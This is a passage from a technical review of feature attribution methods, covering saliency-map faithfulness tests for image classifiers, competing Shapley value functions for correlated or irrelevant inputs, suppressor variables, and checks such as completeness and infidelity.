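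RISE's maps were good for about half of the images and noisy for the rest. Rao and colleagues attribute the noise to pixels in other cells that happen to share masks with important pixels. Someone who saw only a few good examples could easily miss the problem, so the researchers sorted the maps by score and displayed averages from best to worst.

In their extended 2023 version, Rao and colleagues found the same trends in seven convolutional networks. They also made clear that passing DiFull is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful, because the test contains no information about which pixels matter inside the connected cell.

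DiFull also tests only inputs with no path to the output. Guided backpropagation passes almost perfectly because its backward pass cannot reach the disconnected pixels, but it credited the unused input in the earlier two-layer ReLU network, where two paths to the output cancelled. The same limitation applies to LRP. It passed in the standard setup, but Rao and colleagues show that rewriting the network in an equivalent form can make some LRP rules give high scores to pixels without influence.

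### Maps meant for finding objects

Defenders of coarse maps can reply that many users want to locate an object, not divide up a score. Weakly supervised segmentation, for example, means marking every pixel of an object using a classifier trained only on whole-image labels. The classifier may recognise a dog from its face alone, so a map that spreads to the rest of the dog is an advantage. *Region-CAM* (2025) aims to produce more complete object regions for such tasks. Highlighting both animals in a STACK-MIX image would also be correct if the task were to find all the animals.

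Draelos and Carin provide some evidence for this reply. They compared maps with hand-drawn object outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs, using two networks that end in one dense layer without global pooling. They divided the area where map and outline overlap by the total area the two cover. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. On the DenseNet variant, Grad-CAM averaged 29.4% and HiResCAM 28.9%, and HiResCAM did better on nine of the twenty classes, so Grad-CAM's advantage was small. In a separate comparison of 250 pairs of maps, paid volunteers judged Grad-CAM's maps larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

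Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object must not count as evidence that an explanation is correct. If a classifier recognises trains from the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. They instead compared the maps with the locations the model used, and report a distance of 0 for HiResCAM in every class and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. For these networks, however, the true locations are by definition the HiResCAM map, so the zeros follow from the definition and the comparison shows only that the two methods differ.

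A broad map can also describe a model better than a sharp one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps that covered the whole hand with tighter Grad-CAM++ maps that covered the fingers. When the researchers masked everything outside the highlighted region, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 54% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Grad-CAM++. They conclude that the network uses the whole hand. Part of the gap could arise because the larger region preserves more of the image. Either way, the result supports crediting neighbouring regions only when the model uses them.

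A coarse map does not require one weight per channel either. Rao and colleagues found that Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, applied at the last layer, located objects in the original grid game about as well as Grad-CAM and scored almost perfectly on DiFull. They recommend both as alternatives for coarse localisation. They also blurred Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input. On VGG11, with a 257-pixel-wide blurring window, these maps beat Grad-CAM's last-layer maps in the original game, but DiFull scores fell slightly because the blur spread some credit across cell borders.

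Blurring helps some combinations of method and network more than others. On ResNet18 it helped Integrated Gradients but not Gradient×Input. Rao and colleagues suspect the cause is batch normalisation, which centres the activations and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. When they added batch normalisation to VGG11, blurring stopped helping Gradient×Input there too.

### Medical images and vision transformers

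In medicine, a map that highlights the wrong organ can mislead people about whether a model is sound. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network predicted two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for the same predictions. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the two methods disagree.

Later medical studies mostly report related problems without testing for regions the model cannot use. *Med-CAM* (2026) describes Grad-CAM maps of skin lesions that spread to healthy skin, hair and lighting artefacts. It compares the maps with the lesion's outline, which can't rule out that the classifier used the hair. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that Grad-CAM may highlight background or artefacts on tissue slides, but still values it as a quick visual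 check that needs no change to the model.

Some researchers have switched methods because of the theory. *Digital pathology of the living brain*, a study of ADHD diagnosis from brain scans, uses HiResCAM because some of the relevant structures occupy less than 1% of the brain's volume and averaging gradients over the whole volume would lose their position. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM and Layer-CAM for similar reasons, to explain a model that detects small animals in aerial photographs. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* cautions that HiResCAM does not always highlight the diagnostically relevant region either, and that its maps can differ considerably between networks trained for the same task. Differences between the maps are a fault only if the networks rely on the same regions.

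Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention, need separate tests. Rao and colleagues left these models for future work, and two recent evaluations use weaker standards than disconnection. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) proposes a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, but judges localisation by object outlines. *DAVE* (2026) uses the original grid game, bounding boxes and pixel removal. In all these tests except pixel removal, credit outside the target may be legitimate because the model can use the whole image.

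*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a transformer trained on ImageNet. The researchers scored each patch by its relation to the class token, the vector from which the model makes its prediction. Background patches had most of the highest scores, yet masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy. Masking the same share starting with the lowest-scoring reduced it by up to 60%. The researchers suggest that attention had spread information about the object to background positions. If so, a late-layer map could highlight the positions where the network holds information rather than the parts of the image that supplied it. However, their patch score is not an attribution method, and the background patches were still connected to the output.

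*Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) describes a suitable transformer, which classifies irregular pieces of painted plaster. Its attention mask prevents background-only patches from interacting with the painted patches or the class token. These background patches cannot affect the prediction, so any credit an attribution method gave them would be an error.

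## Shapley values and the meaning of "uninvolved"

When an image classifier is disconnected from a strip of the image, the pixels in that strip are clearly uninvolved. Uninvolved inputs are harder to define in tabular data, because the columns are usually correlated. A column the model never uses can still carry a lot of information about the columns it does use, and researchers disagree about whether it should get credit for that. The Shapley value does not settle this, because the credit it assigns depends on the value function, which is the rule for handling missing inputs.

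### How an unused input earns a score

Suppose a lender's model returns 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else. Let x1 be 1 if an applicant has a high income, and x2 be 1 if she lives in an expensive district. The model is f = x1, so x2 is an unused input. Each input is 1 for half of the applicants, and 90% of those in expensive districts have a high income. We want to explain the output for an applicant who has a high income and lives in an expensive district.

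The conditional value function averages the output over the applicants who share the known values. The marginal value function keeps the known values but draws the missing ones from all applicants, whether or not the resulting combinations ever occur. In this example, the two differ only when x2 is known and x1 is not:

| Known inputs | Average output, conditional | Average output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
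| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 |

With the conditional value function, x2 adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.2. Similarly, x1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so it scores 0.3. Both pairs of scores sum to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

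The conditional scores violate the dummy property but still satisfy Shapley's dummy axiom. Both can be true because, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the axiom concerns the value function v, while the dummy property concerns the model f. Here x2 never changes f, but it changes v because knowing an applicant's district gives some information about her income.

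Whether a score meets the two requirements also depends on the value function. Under the conditional value function, x2 has an independent effect of 0.4, and the two inputs have an interaction effect of −0.4 because they are redundant. x2's score of 0.2 therefore meets both requirements. Under the marginal value function, every effect that includes x2 is zero, so a score of 0.2 would be unrelated allocation.

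Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, therefore separate game-theoretic axioms, which concern the value function, from functional axioms, which concern the model. They construct a "pointwise" game for each case being explained. An input can have no effect in this game even though the model depends on it, for example because it already equals its baseline value. In the income example, by contrast, an input affects the game but not the model.

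The dummy property holds whenever the values that fill in for missing inputs do not depend on the known values, because learning the value of an unused input then can't change the average output. Fixed baselines and the marginal value function satisfy this condition, but the conditional value function does not.

Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear regression to data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional Shapley values still gave credit to the other seven. They warn that such scores could mislead a fairness audit, since a sensitive field can receive substantial credit even if the model doesn't use it.

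Estimating the conditional averages directly from the data creates another problem when no two patients share a value for any input, as often happens with precise measurements. Learning any one value then identifies the patient, so the first input in each order gets the whole output change. Averaged over all orders, the ten inputs receive equal scores, regardless of what the model does. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as similar.

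### The case for breaking the dependence

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that attribution is a causal question. They distinguish an applicant's real properties from the numbers entered into the model. The applicant's real income and district may influence each other or have a common cause, but only the entered numbers cause the model's output.

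We can measure the effect of one entered number by setting it by hand and leaving the others with their usual joint distribution. This is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Changing the district field on a form does not change the income field, so the intervention breaks the dependence between them. The resulting average is the marginal one, and we can compute it without knowing how income and district are related in the world.

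Janzing and colleagues responded to a mismatch in SHAP, the popular software package for Shapley-based scores. Its theory used conditional averages, but its developers approximated them with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was conceptually right and the theory wrong. They advise against changing the software to estimate the conditional averages more accurately.

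The argument is convincing if the question is what the software does with an entered number. It is less convincing for someone who uses the model to learn about the world and does not particularly care which of two correlated columns the model happens to use.

### Inputs that cannot exist

Breaking the dependence means running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the objection by Frye and colleagues that this evaluates the model on "impossible data points". The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

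To see how much this can matter, suppose that income and district always agree. The functions x1, x2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 then give the same output for every real applicant. At (1, 1), they receive these scores:

| Model | Marginal scores of x1 and x2 | Conditional scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 10·x1 − 9·x2 | 5, −4.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The marginal scores in the last row are large because the third model returns 10 at (1, 0) and −9 at (0, 1), two inputs that never occur. The conditional scores don't depend on these outputs, but they also can't show which column a model reads.

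Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit the marginal value function's reliance on unusual inputs. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether conditional scores resist this manipulation. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and biased it by adding 0.1 times the value of the "sex" field to the income label. They then retrained the network so that this field had the opposite effect on unlikely inputs. The predictions stayed the same for over 99% of test cases.

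Baseline and marginal scores for "sex" dropped sharply and became negative, although the network was still biased on realistic cases. The two estimates of conditional scores that Yeh and colleagues tested also fell by more than half. Conditional scores were harder to manipulate because conditional averages give impossible inputs no weight. They could still be manipulated because those averages can give rare inputs a lot of weight when the known values are themselves rare.

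### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". In an experiment with health records from 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so the marginal score of body mass index was zero. Its conditional score was not zero, because body mass index correlates with the other inputs, and the scores of those inputs became smaller.

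Chen and colleagues see a use for this in detecting bias. If a lender deletes a protected field but keeps others that reveal it, the deleted field's conditional score could expose the model's use of those proxies, whereas its marginal score would always be zero. But a nonzero conditional score does not prove that a model discriminates through a proxy, because the same score can arise when the model uses the field directly. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

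They then compared the two kinds of score on two tasks. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by their scores. They replaced up to ten of these inputs with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

This result is nearly inevitable because, for a linear model, the marginal score of input i is β(i)·(x(i) − mean), where β(i) is its coefficient. The log odds fall by exactly this amount when the input returns to its mean, so the marginal ranking always picks the most effective change next. The experiment confirms that these scores describe the model, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one property without changing the others.

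For the second task, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a LASSO regression, which tends to select only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking them by marginal scores. Crediting genes that the model ignores was useful here because the goal was to find candidates for further testing.

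Marginal scores can also spread credit across correlated inputs if the model uses them all. Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated inputs, and its marginal scores spread the credit without assigning any to an unused input. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore choose a suitable model and still explain it with marginal scores.

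### Weighting outputs by their probability

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise called Joint Baseline Shapley. It replaces missing inputs with baseline values, as usual, but multiplies the model's output by the probability of the resulting input:

v(S) = f(composite input) · p(composite input).

Impossible inputs then contribute nothing. In the census experiment, the score for "sex" hardly changed after the retraining. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, which include robustness to changes in the model on unlikely inputs.

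Their dummy axiom is weaker than the dummy property because it requires a score of zero only for inputs that affect neither the model's output nor the probability. In the income example, the probability of (1, 1) is 0.45 and that of (1, 0) is 0.05. With a baseline of (0, 0), the value function is 0 for no inputs, 0.05 for x1, 0 for x2 and 0.45 for both. The scores are 0.25 for x1 and 0.20 for x2, so x2, which the model doesn't use, still gets almost half of the credit.

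The scores also sum to 0.45 instead of the output change of 1, because they explain the product of output and probability. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from images and measured how quickly the product and the model's output each fell, using the area under the curve, where lower is better. Their method did better than ordinary baseline Shapley values for the product (0.207 against 0.27) but worse for the output alone (0.549 against 0.504). The method is a good choice for someone who wants to discount unusual inputs, but it does not reconcile the two meanings of "uninvolved".

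### When one input causes another

Conditional scores treat the relation between two inputs as symmetric, even when one causes the other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead defines the value function by interventions on the real properties that the inputs measure, not on the numbers entered into the model. An input then scores zero if it never contributes to the prediction, either directly or through other inputs.

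In the income example, the score for district (x2) now depends on facts outside the dataset. If moving to an expensive district raises people's incomes, and this accounts for the whole correlation, x2 scores 0.2 for its indirect effect. If a high income leads people to move there, or a third factor causes both, x2 scores 0, even though the model and the data are the same in all three cases.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises both standard value functions on these grounds. Marginal scores miss the indirect effect of a cause, while conditional scores can give an effect credit that belongs to its cause. The paper's method, DAG-SHAP, uses a causal diagram and intervenes on its individual arrows instead of whole inputs. It requires a score of zero for an input with no "exogenous" influence, meaning influence that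 does not come from other inputs. This defines "uninvolved" precisely, but only analysts who know the causal diagram can use the definition.

### TreeSHAP and the order of the questions

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values quickly for decision trees, which make predictions through a series of tests on the inputs. Its original, path-dependent version needs no separate reference data. When a test involves a missing input, the method follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each one. Sundararajan and Najmi found the method's assumptions unclear until Scott Lundberg, one of its developers, told them that it implicitly draws inputs from "the distribution generated by the tree".

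The scores can therefore depend on how the tree is built. In the income example, two different trees can both compute f = x1. One splits only on x1. The other splits first on x2 and then on x1 in both branches, with the same outputs in each branch.

| Tree | Average output if only x2 is known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks about x1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| asks about x2, then x1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

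In the second tree, knowing that x2 = 1 sends the calculation down a branch where 90% of the training cases have x1 = 1. A random forest can contain such trees because it chooses the input for each question from a random subset. Path-dependent TreeSHAP always gives zero to an input that appears in no question, but it can credit an input that appears in one without affecting the tree's output. It can also give different scores for two models that compute the same function.

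Janzing and colleagues note that the developers later changed TreeSHAP in line with the causal argument. The SHAP package now computes marginal scores for trees if the analyst supplies reference data, and path-dependent scores otherwise. If analysts report "SHAP values" without saying which version they used, readers cannot tell whether an unused input could have received credit.

Practice in 2026 remains divided between conditional and marginal Shapley values. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call conditional values the standard and do not consider marginal ones. Yet Gevaert and Saeys list the widely used KernelSHAP as a marginal method.

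To reduce the computation needed to estimate conditional averages, Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables, to predict the model's output from each subset of inputs without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests and only slightly worse than the best one in the rest. Better estimates solve the problem of unique values, but they still give credit to unused inputs. In the income example, x2 gets a score of 0.2 even with a perfect estimate.

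### Inputs that do nothing to guarantee the output

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a logical definition of an uninvolved input that applies even when inputs are independent. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. The set is minimal if dropping any member makes it insufficient. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Such an input also belongs to no minimal set of inputs that could be changed to alter the prediction.

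An unused input is always irrelevant, because a sufficient set that contains it remains sufficient without it. But an input can also be irrelevant to one prediction while the model uses it for others. For example, x1 OR x2 outputs 1 at (1, 0). Fixing x1 = 1 guarantees this output, and fixing x2 = 0 contributes nothing to the guarantee, so x2 is irrelevant to this prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The average output is then 3/4 if neither input is known, 1 if x1 is known, 1/2 if x2 is known and 1 if both are known. The input x1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, for a Shapley value of 3/8. The irrelevant input x2 subtracts 1/4 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, for a Shapley value of −1/8.

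Because the inputs are independent, the conditional and marginal value functions are equal here. The input x2 receives credit because the Shapley value also counts its effect while x1 is still unknown. At that point, learning that x2 = 0 makes an output of 1 less likely.

The mismatch can be much larger. The first example below comes from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), and the other two come from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023).

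| Function | Input | Output | Irrelevant | Shapley values in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if x1 = 1; otherwise 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | x2 | 0, 0.25 |
| x2 if x3 = 1; otherwise x1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | none | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
| 1 if x4 = 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1; otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | x4 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

In the first row, x1 = 1 guarantees the output by itself but scores 0, while the irrelevant x2 gets all the credit. The average output is 0.75 if nothing is known and 1.25 if only x2 is known. Learning x1 first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. In the last row, the irrelevant input has the largest score.

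Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such failures occur for arbitrarily large numbers of inputs. They also give lower bounds on how many Boolean functions are affected, but these bounds are loose, as they acknowledge, and give little indication of how common the failures are. For four inputs, at least about 250 of the 65,536 functions give an irrelevant input a nonzero score, and the guaranteed share shrinks rapidly as inputs are added. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to functions whose output can change only at a limited rate, so abrupt jumps in output do not explain the failures.

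### Is logical irrelevance the right standard?

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant to explain why an output differs from the average, not what guarantees that output. In the first row of the table, the output of 1 is 0.25 above the average, and learning x2 first raises the average by 0.5. Someone who wants to know why this output is above average may well find x2 informative.

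Huang and Marques-Silva point to earlier claims that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Whether their examples contradict these claims depends on what "influence" means. For the function in the first row, x2 affects the output when x1 = 0, so the dummy property doesn't apply. But x2 has no effect when x1 = 1, the value in the case being explained, so a reader of that one explanation could reasonably expect a score of zero.

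Even if the average over all combinations is a poor reference, replacing it with a baseline of (0, 0) does not work in general. For the OR example, this baseline gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, as the logical definition requires. But for the first function in the table, it gives x1 a score of 0.5 and the irrelevant x2 a score of 1.

The dispute about impossible inputs also affects the logical definition, because a guarantee must normally hold for every combination of values, even those that never occur. Suppose again that income and district always agree. If we count only combinations that occur, x2 = 1 guarantees that f = x1 returns 1. The set containing only x2 is then sufficient, so x2 counts as relevant even though the model never uses it.

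NeurIPS rejected the refutation paper in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of a companion paper, Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), which makes the same case with a small decision tree.

### Shapley values built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues now advocate corrected scores that keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a logical value function. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) belong to the same line of work.

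An irrelevant input then always scores zero. If a set S is sufficient after the input is added, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set, which by definition excludes that input. S therefore already contained the minimal set, so v(S) was 1 before the addition. For both the OR example and the first function in the table, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

These scores no longer divide up the output change. They sum to 1 whatever the size of the output, and none is negative, so they can't show that an input worked against the prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) offers further variants and uses the link between sufficient sets and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed to alter a prediction.

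The guarantee is also hard to meet for models with numerical outputs. In a network where every pixel affects the output slightly, only the full set of pixels guarantees the exact output, so each of n pixels scores 1/n. Létoffé and colleagues allow outputs within a chosen distance to count as equal, and the set of irrelevant inputs then depends on that distance.

Shapley values that respect logical relevance may also be harder to compute. Exact Shapley values based on average outputs can be computed efficiently for a class of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no version that respects logical relevance can be computed efficiently for the same class unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

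### Suppressor variables

So far, the dispute has concerned inputs that the model doesn't use, or doesn't need for a particular prediction. The opposite problem arises when a model needs an input that contains no information about what it predicts. Suppose that a signal and some noise are independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and that

x1 = signal + noise, x2 = noise.

The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly. It uses x2 in every case, although x2 by itself contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from x1.

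| Signal, noise | x1, x2 | Output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the second row, the marginal scores give all the credit to the noise measurement. This correctly describes the arithmetic, because x1 is at its average of 0 and the output of 1 comes from subtracting −1. Janzing and colleagues defend scores of zero for inputs at their mean because such inputs do not move the output away from its average. But someone who used the scores to find the signal would pick the wrong input.

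Conditional scores do not solve this either. Knowing x2 alone never changes the expected output, so its independent effect is zero. In the second row, however, only knowing both inputs reveals the signal. The two inputs share the resulting interaction effect of 1 equally, so x2 gets half.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) raised this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A model that decodes brain activity may put a large weight on a sensor that records only interference, because subtracting the interference cleans up the other sensors' readings. A researcher might then conclude that the brain area under that sensor is involved in the task. Haufe and colleagues recommend converting a linear model's weights into patterns, which show how each input varies with the signal. With a single output, each input's pattern value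 is its covariance with the output divided by the output's variance. In the example above, the weights are 1 and −1, and the pattern values are 1 and 0.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test for attribution methods. They proposed that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target, and they generated data in which all such associations were known. Most of the methods they tested, which included SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, could not distinguish important inputs from suppressors. In 2023, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a problem with two inputs and correlated noise, and found that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor a nonzero score.

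These results show that a high score is not evidence that an input is associated with the target, although doctors and scientists may want to use it that way. The methods may still describe the model correctly. The model x1 − x2 depends on x2, so a score of zero for x2 would hide that dependence.

Testing each input separately for association can also miss joint effects. In an XOR of fair coin flips, no single input is associated with the output, so every input would count as uninvolved. Similarly, x2 in the suppressor example becomes informative about the signal once x1 is known.

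Later work has tried to extend the pattern approach to nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which fits a linear approximation near one input and converts its weights into a local pattern. On a benchmark of images with known signals, PatternLocal gave less credit to suppressors than the other methods tested. Like Haufe's patterns, its scores describe the data, so they may give no credit to an input that the model relies on.

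### What each definition says about x2

The table applies six definitions of "uninvolved" to the input x2 in three of the examples. Each entry gives the verdict, then the score of x2 under the method in the first column. Joint Baseline Shapley uses a baseline of zero.

| x2 is uninvolved if … | x1 at (1, 1), inputs correlated | x1 OR x2 at (1, 0) | x1 − x2 at (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's output never depends on it (marginal Shapley value) | yes, 0 | no, −1/8 | no, 1 |
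| knowing it never changes the expected output (conditional Shapley value) | no, 0.2 | no, −1/8 | no, 1/2 |
| neither the output nor the probability of the input depends on it (Joint Baseline Shapley) | no, 0.2 | no, 0 | no, 1/4 |
| it affects the output neither directly nor through other inputs (causal Shapley value) | yes, 0; but no, 0.2 if x2 causes x1 | no, −1/8 | no, 1; or 1/2 if x2 is a cause of x1 |
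| it belongs to no minimal sufficient set (Shapley value built on guarantees) | yes, 0 | yes, 0 | no, 1/2 |
| it has no association with the target (Haufe's pattern) | no, 0.8 | no, 2/3 | yes, 0 |

The pattern values in the last row use the model's output as the target. They describe the whole dataset rather than one case, so they do not add up to an output change.

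## How to detect both failures

Anyone testing an attribution method must first decide what "uninvolved" means, because a conditional Shapley value credits some unused inputs by design. The tests below assume a fixed baseline, under which an unused input should score zero. They range from a check that needs one extra run of the model to one that reveals the shares w(i,S).

### Comparing the sum with the output change

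The simplest test is to add up all the scores and compare the sum with f(x) − f(b), the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. In the study room example, Occlusion-1 fails because its scores sum to 9 instead of 5, while the Shapley value passes.

The comparison must use the same baseline as the attribution method. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) alone does not work in general, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves with a constant function. No input affects a constant function, so every score should be zero, but f(x) equals the constant, which may not be zero.

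A gap between the two numbers means either that the method allocates some effects incompletely or that the calculation is imprecise. More samples or integration steps shrink a gap caused by imprecision but not one built into the method. A matching sum is much weaker evidence, because errors can cancel, as in x1·x2 − x3·x4, and the sum does not depend on which inputs received the credit. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom. For those methods, it can only find faults in the software.

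Checking the sum in parts catches some errors that cancel out in the total. If the inputs form two groups that do not interact with each other, the scores in each group must add up to the output change that group produces by itself. In x1·x2 − x3·x4, the first two inputs change the output by 1, so scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 2, fail the check.

### Infidelity

A stricter property, sensitivity-N, applies the sum check to smaller sets of inputs. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes it as requiring the scores of any N inputs to sum to the output change from removing those inputs. If inputs interact, no scores can satisfy this for every N. In the study room, N = 1 requires the scores 5, 2, 2 and 0, which sum to 9, but N = 4 requires a sum of 5. Failing at one value of N is therefore not evidence of a bad method.

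Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced this pass-or-fail property with an average error:

infidelity = average of (predicted output change − actual output change)².

The analyst chooses which perturbations to average over. If a perturbation removes inputs, the predicted change is the sum of those inputs' scores.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the choice of perturbations determines which scores are best. If the only perturbation moves the whole input to the baseline, every complete set of scores has zero infidelity. Occlusion-1 is best for perturbations that remove one input at a time, and the Shapley value is best for those that remove random subsets with KernelSHAP's weights. The table gives the infidelity of four sets of scores for the study room. The perturbations in the last column remove each object independently with probability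 1/2.

| Scores of book, desk, lamp, window | All removed together | One removed at a time | Random subset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: 3.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Occlusion-1: 5, 2, 2, 0 | 16 | 0 | 3.50 |
| joint effect split four ways: 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| best scores for random subsets: 3.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The scores in the last row show both failures. They give the unused window 0.4 and sum to 6.1, yet no other scores have lower infidelity for random subsets. The actual loss grows quickly with the first removals and then levels off. A sum of scores cannot level off, and giving the window some credit brings the predictions closer to the actual loss on average.

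In image experiments, Yeh and colleagues removed random square patches. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation had a lower infidelity (0.15) than Integrated Gradients (0.24), even though it can credit unused inputs. Scores computed to minimise infidelity reached 0.04.

Infidelity is more informative when the perturbations match the question. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. They then asked 16 people to work out from explanations which half the classifier used. With scores that minimised infidelity for removing a whole half, people were right 88% of the time, compared with 47% to 53% for three gradient-based methods. This shows that the scores identified the correct half, but not that they divided the credit correctly within it.

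Using two small networks trained on MNIST and again removing square patches, Deng and colleagues plotted each method's infidelity against the number of their three principles it satisfied. Methods that satisfied all three usually had lower infidelity, but low infidelity did not guarantee that a method satisfied them. One of the three principles is low approximation error, so the plot cannot show how infidelity relates to either allocation requirement by itself.

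Infidelity scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024), for example, multiplies every input by a random number between 0 and 1 instead of removing patches. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the distribution of perturbations an explicit part of the metric. It also reverses the sign, so a higher score means a more faithful explanation.

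### Adding an input that cannot matter

An analyst can test directly whether a method credits uninvolved inputs by adding an input that the model ignores and checking whether its score is zero. The new input must differ from its baseline value, because methods such as Integrated Gradients automatically give zero to any input that equals its baseline. For images, researchers instead cut the model's connections from part of the picture, as in DiFull and the masked VGG16.

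An input with no connection to the output is an easy test for methods that pass credit backward, because the credit has no route to it. A harder version connects the new input u through two units that cancel:

f(x) + ReLU(u) − ReLU(u).

For u = 1, the true slope is 0, but guided backpropagation blocks the negative route and returns 1.

Even this version cannot detect misplaced credit among the inputs the model uses. It also does not check whether the scores add up to the right total, so Occlusion-1 passes.

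Quantus, a toolkit that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, automates a related test. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists axiomatic metrics as one of the toolkit's six groups. This group includes completeness, which is the sum check, and non-sensitivity, which varies the existing inputs to find those that leave the output unchanged, then counts the mismatches between these inputs and the ones with a score of zero.

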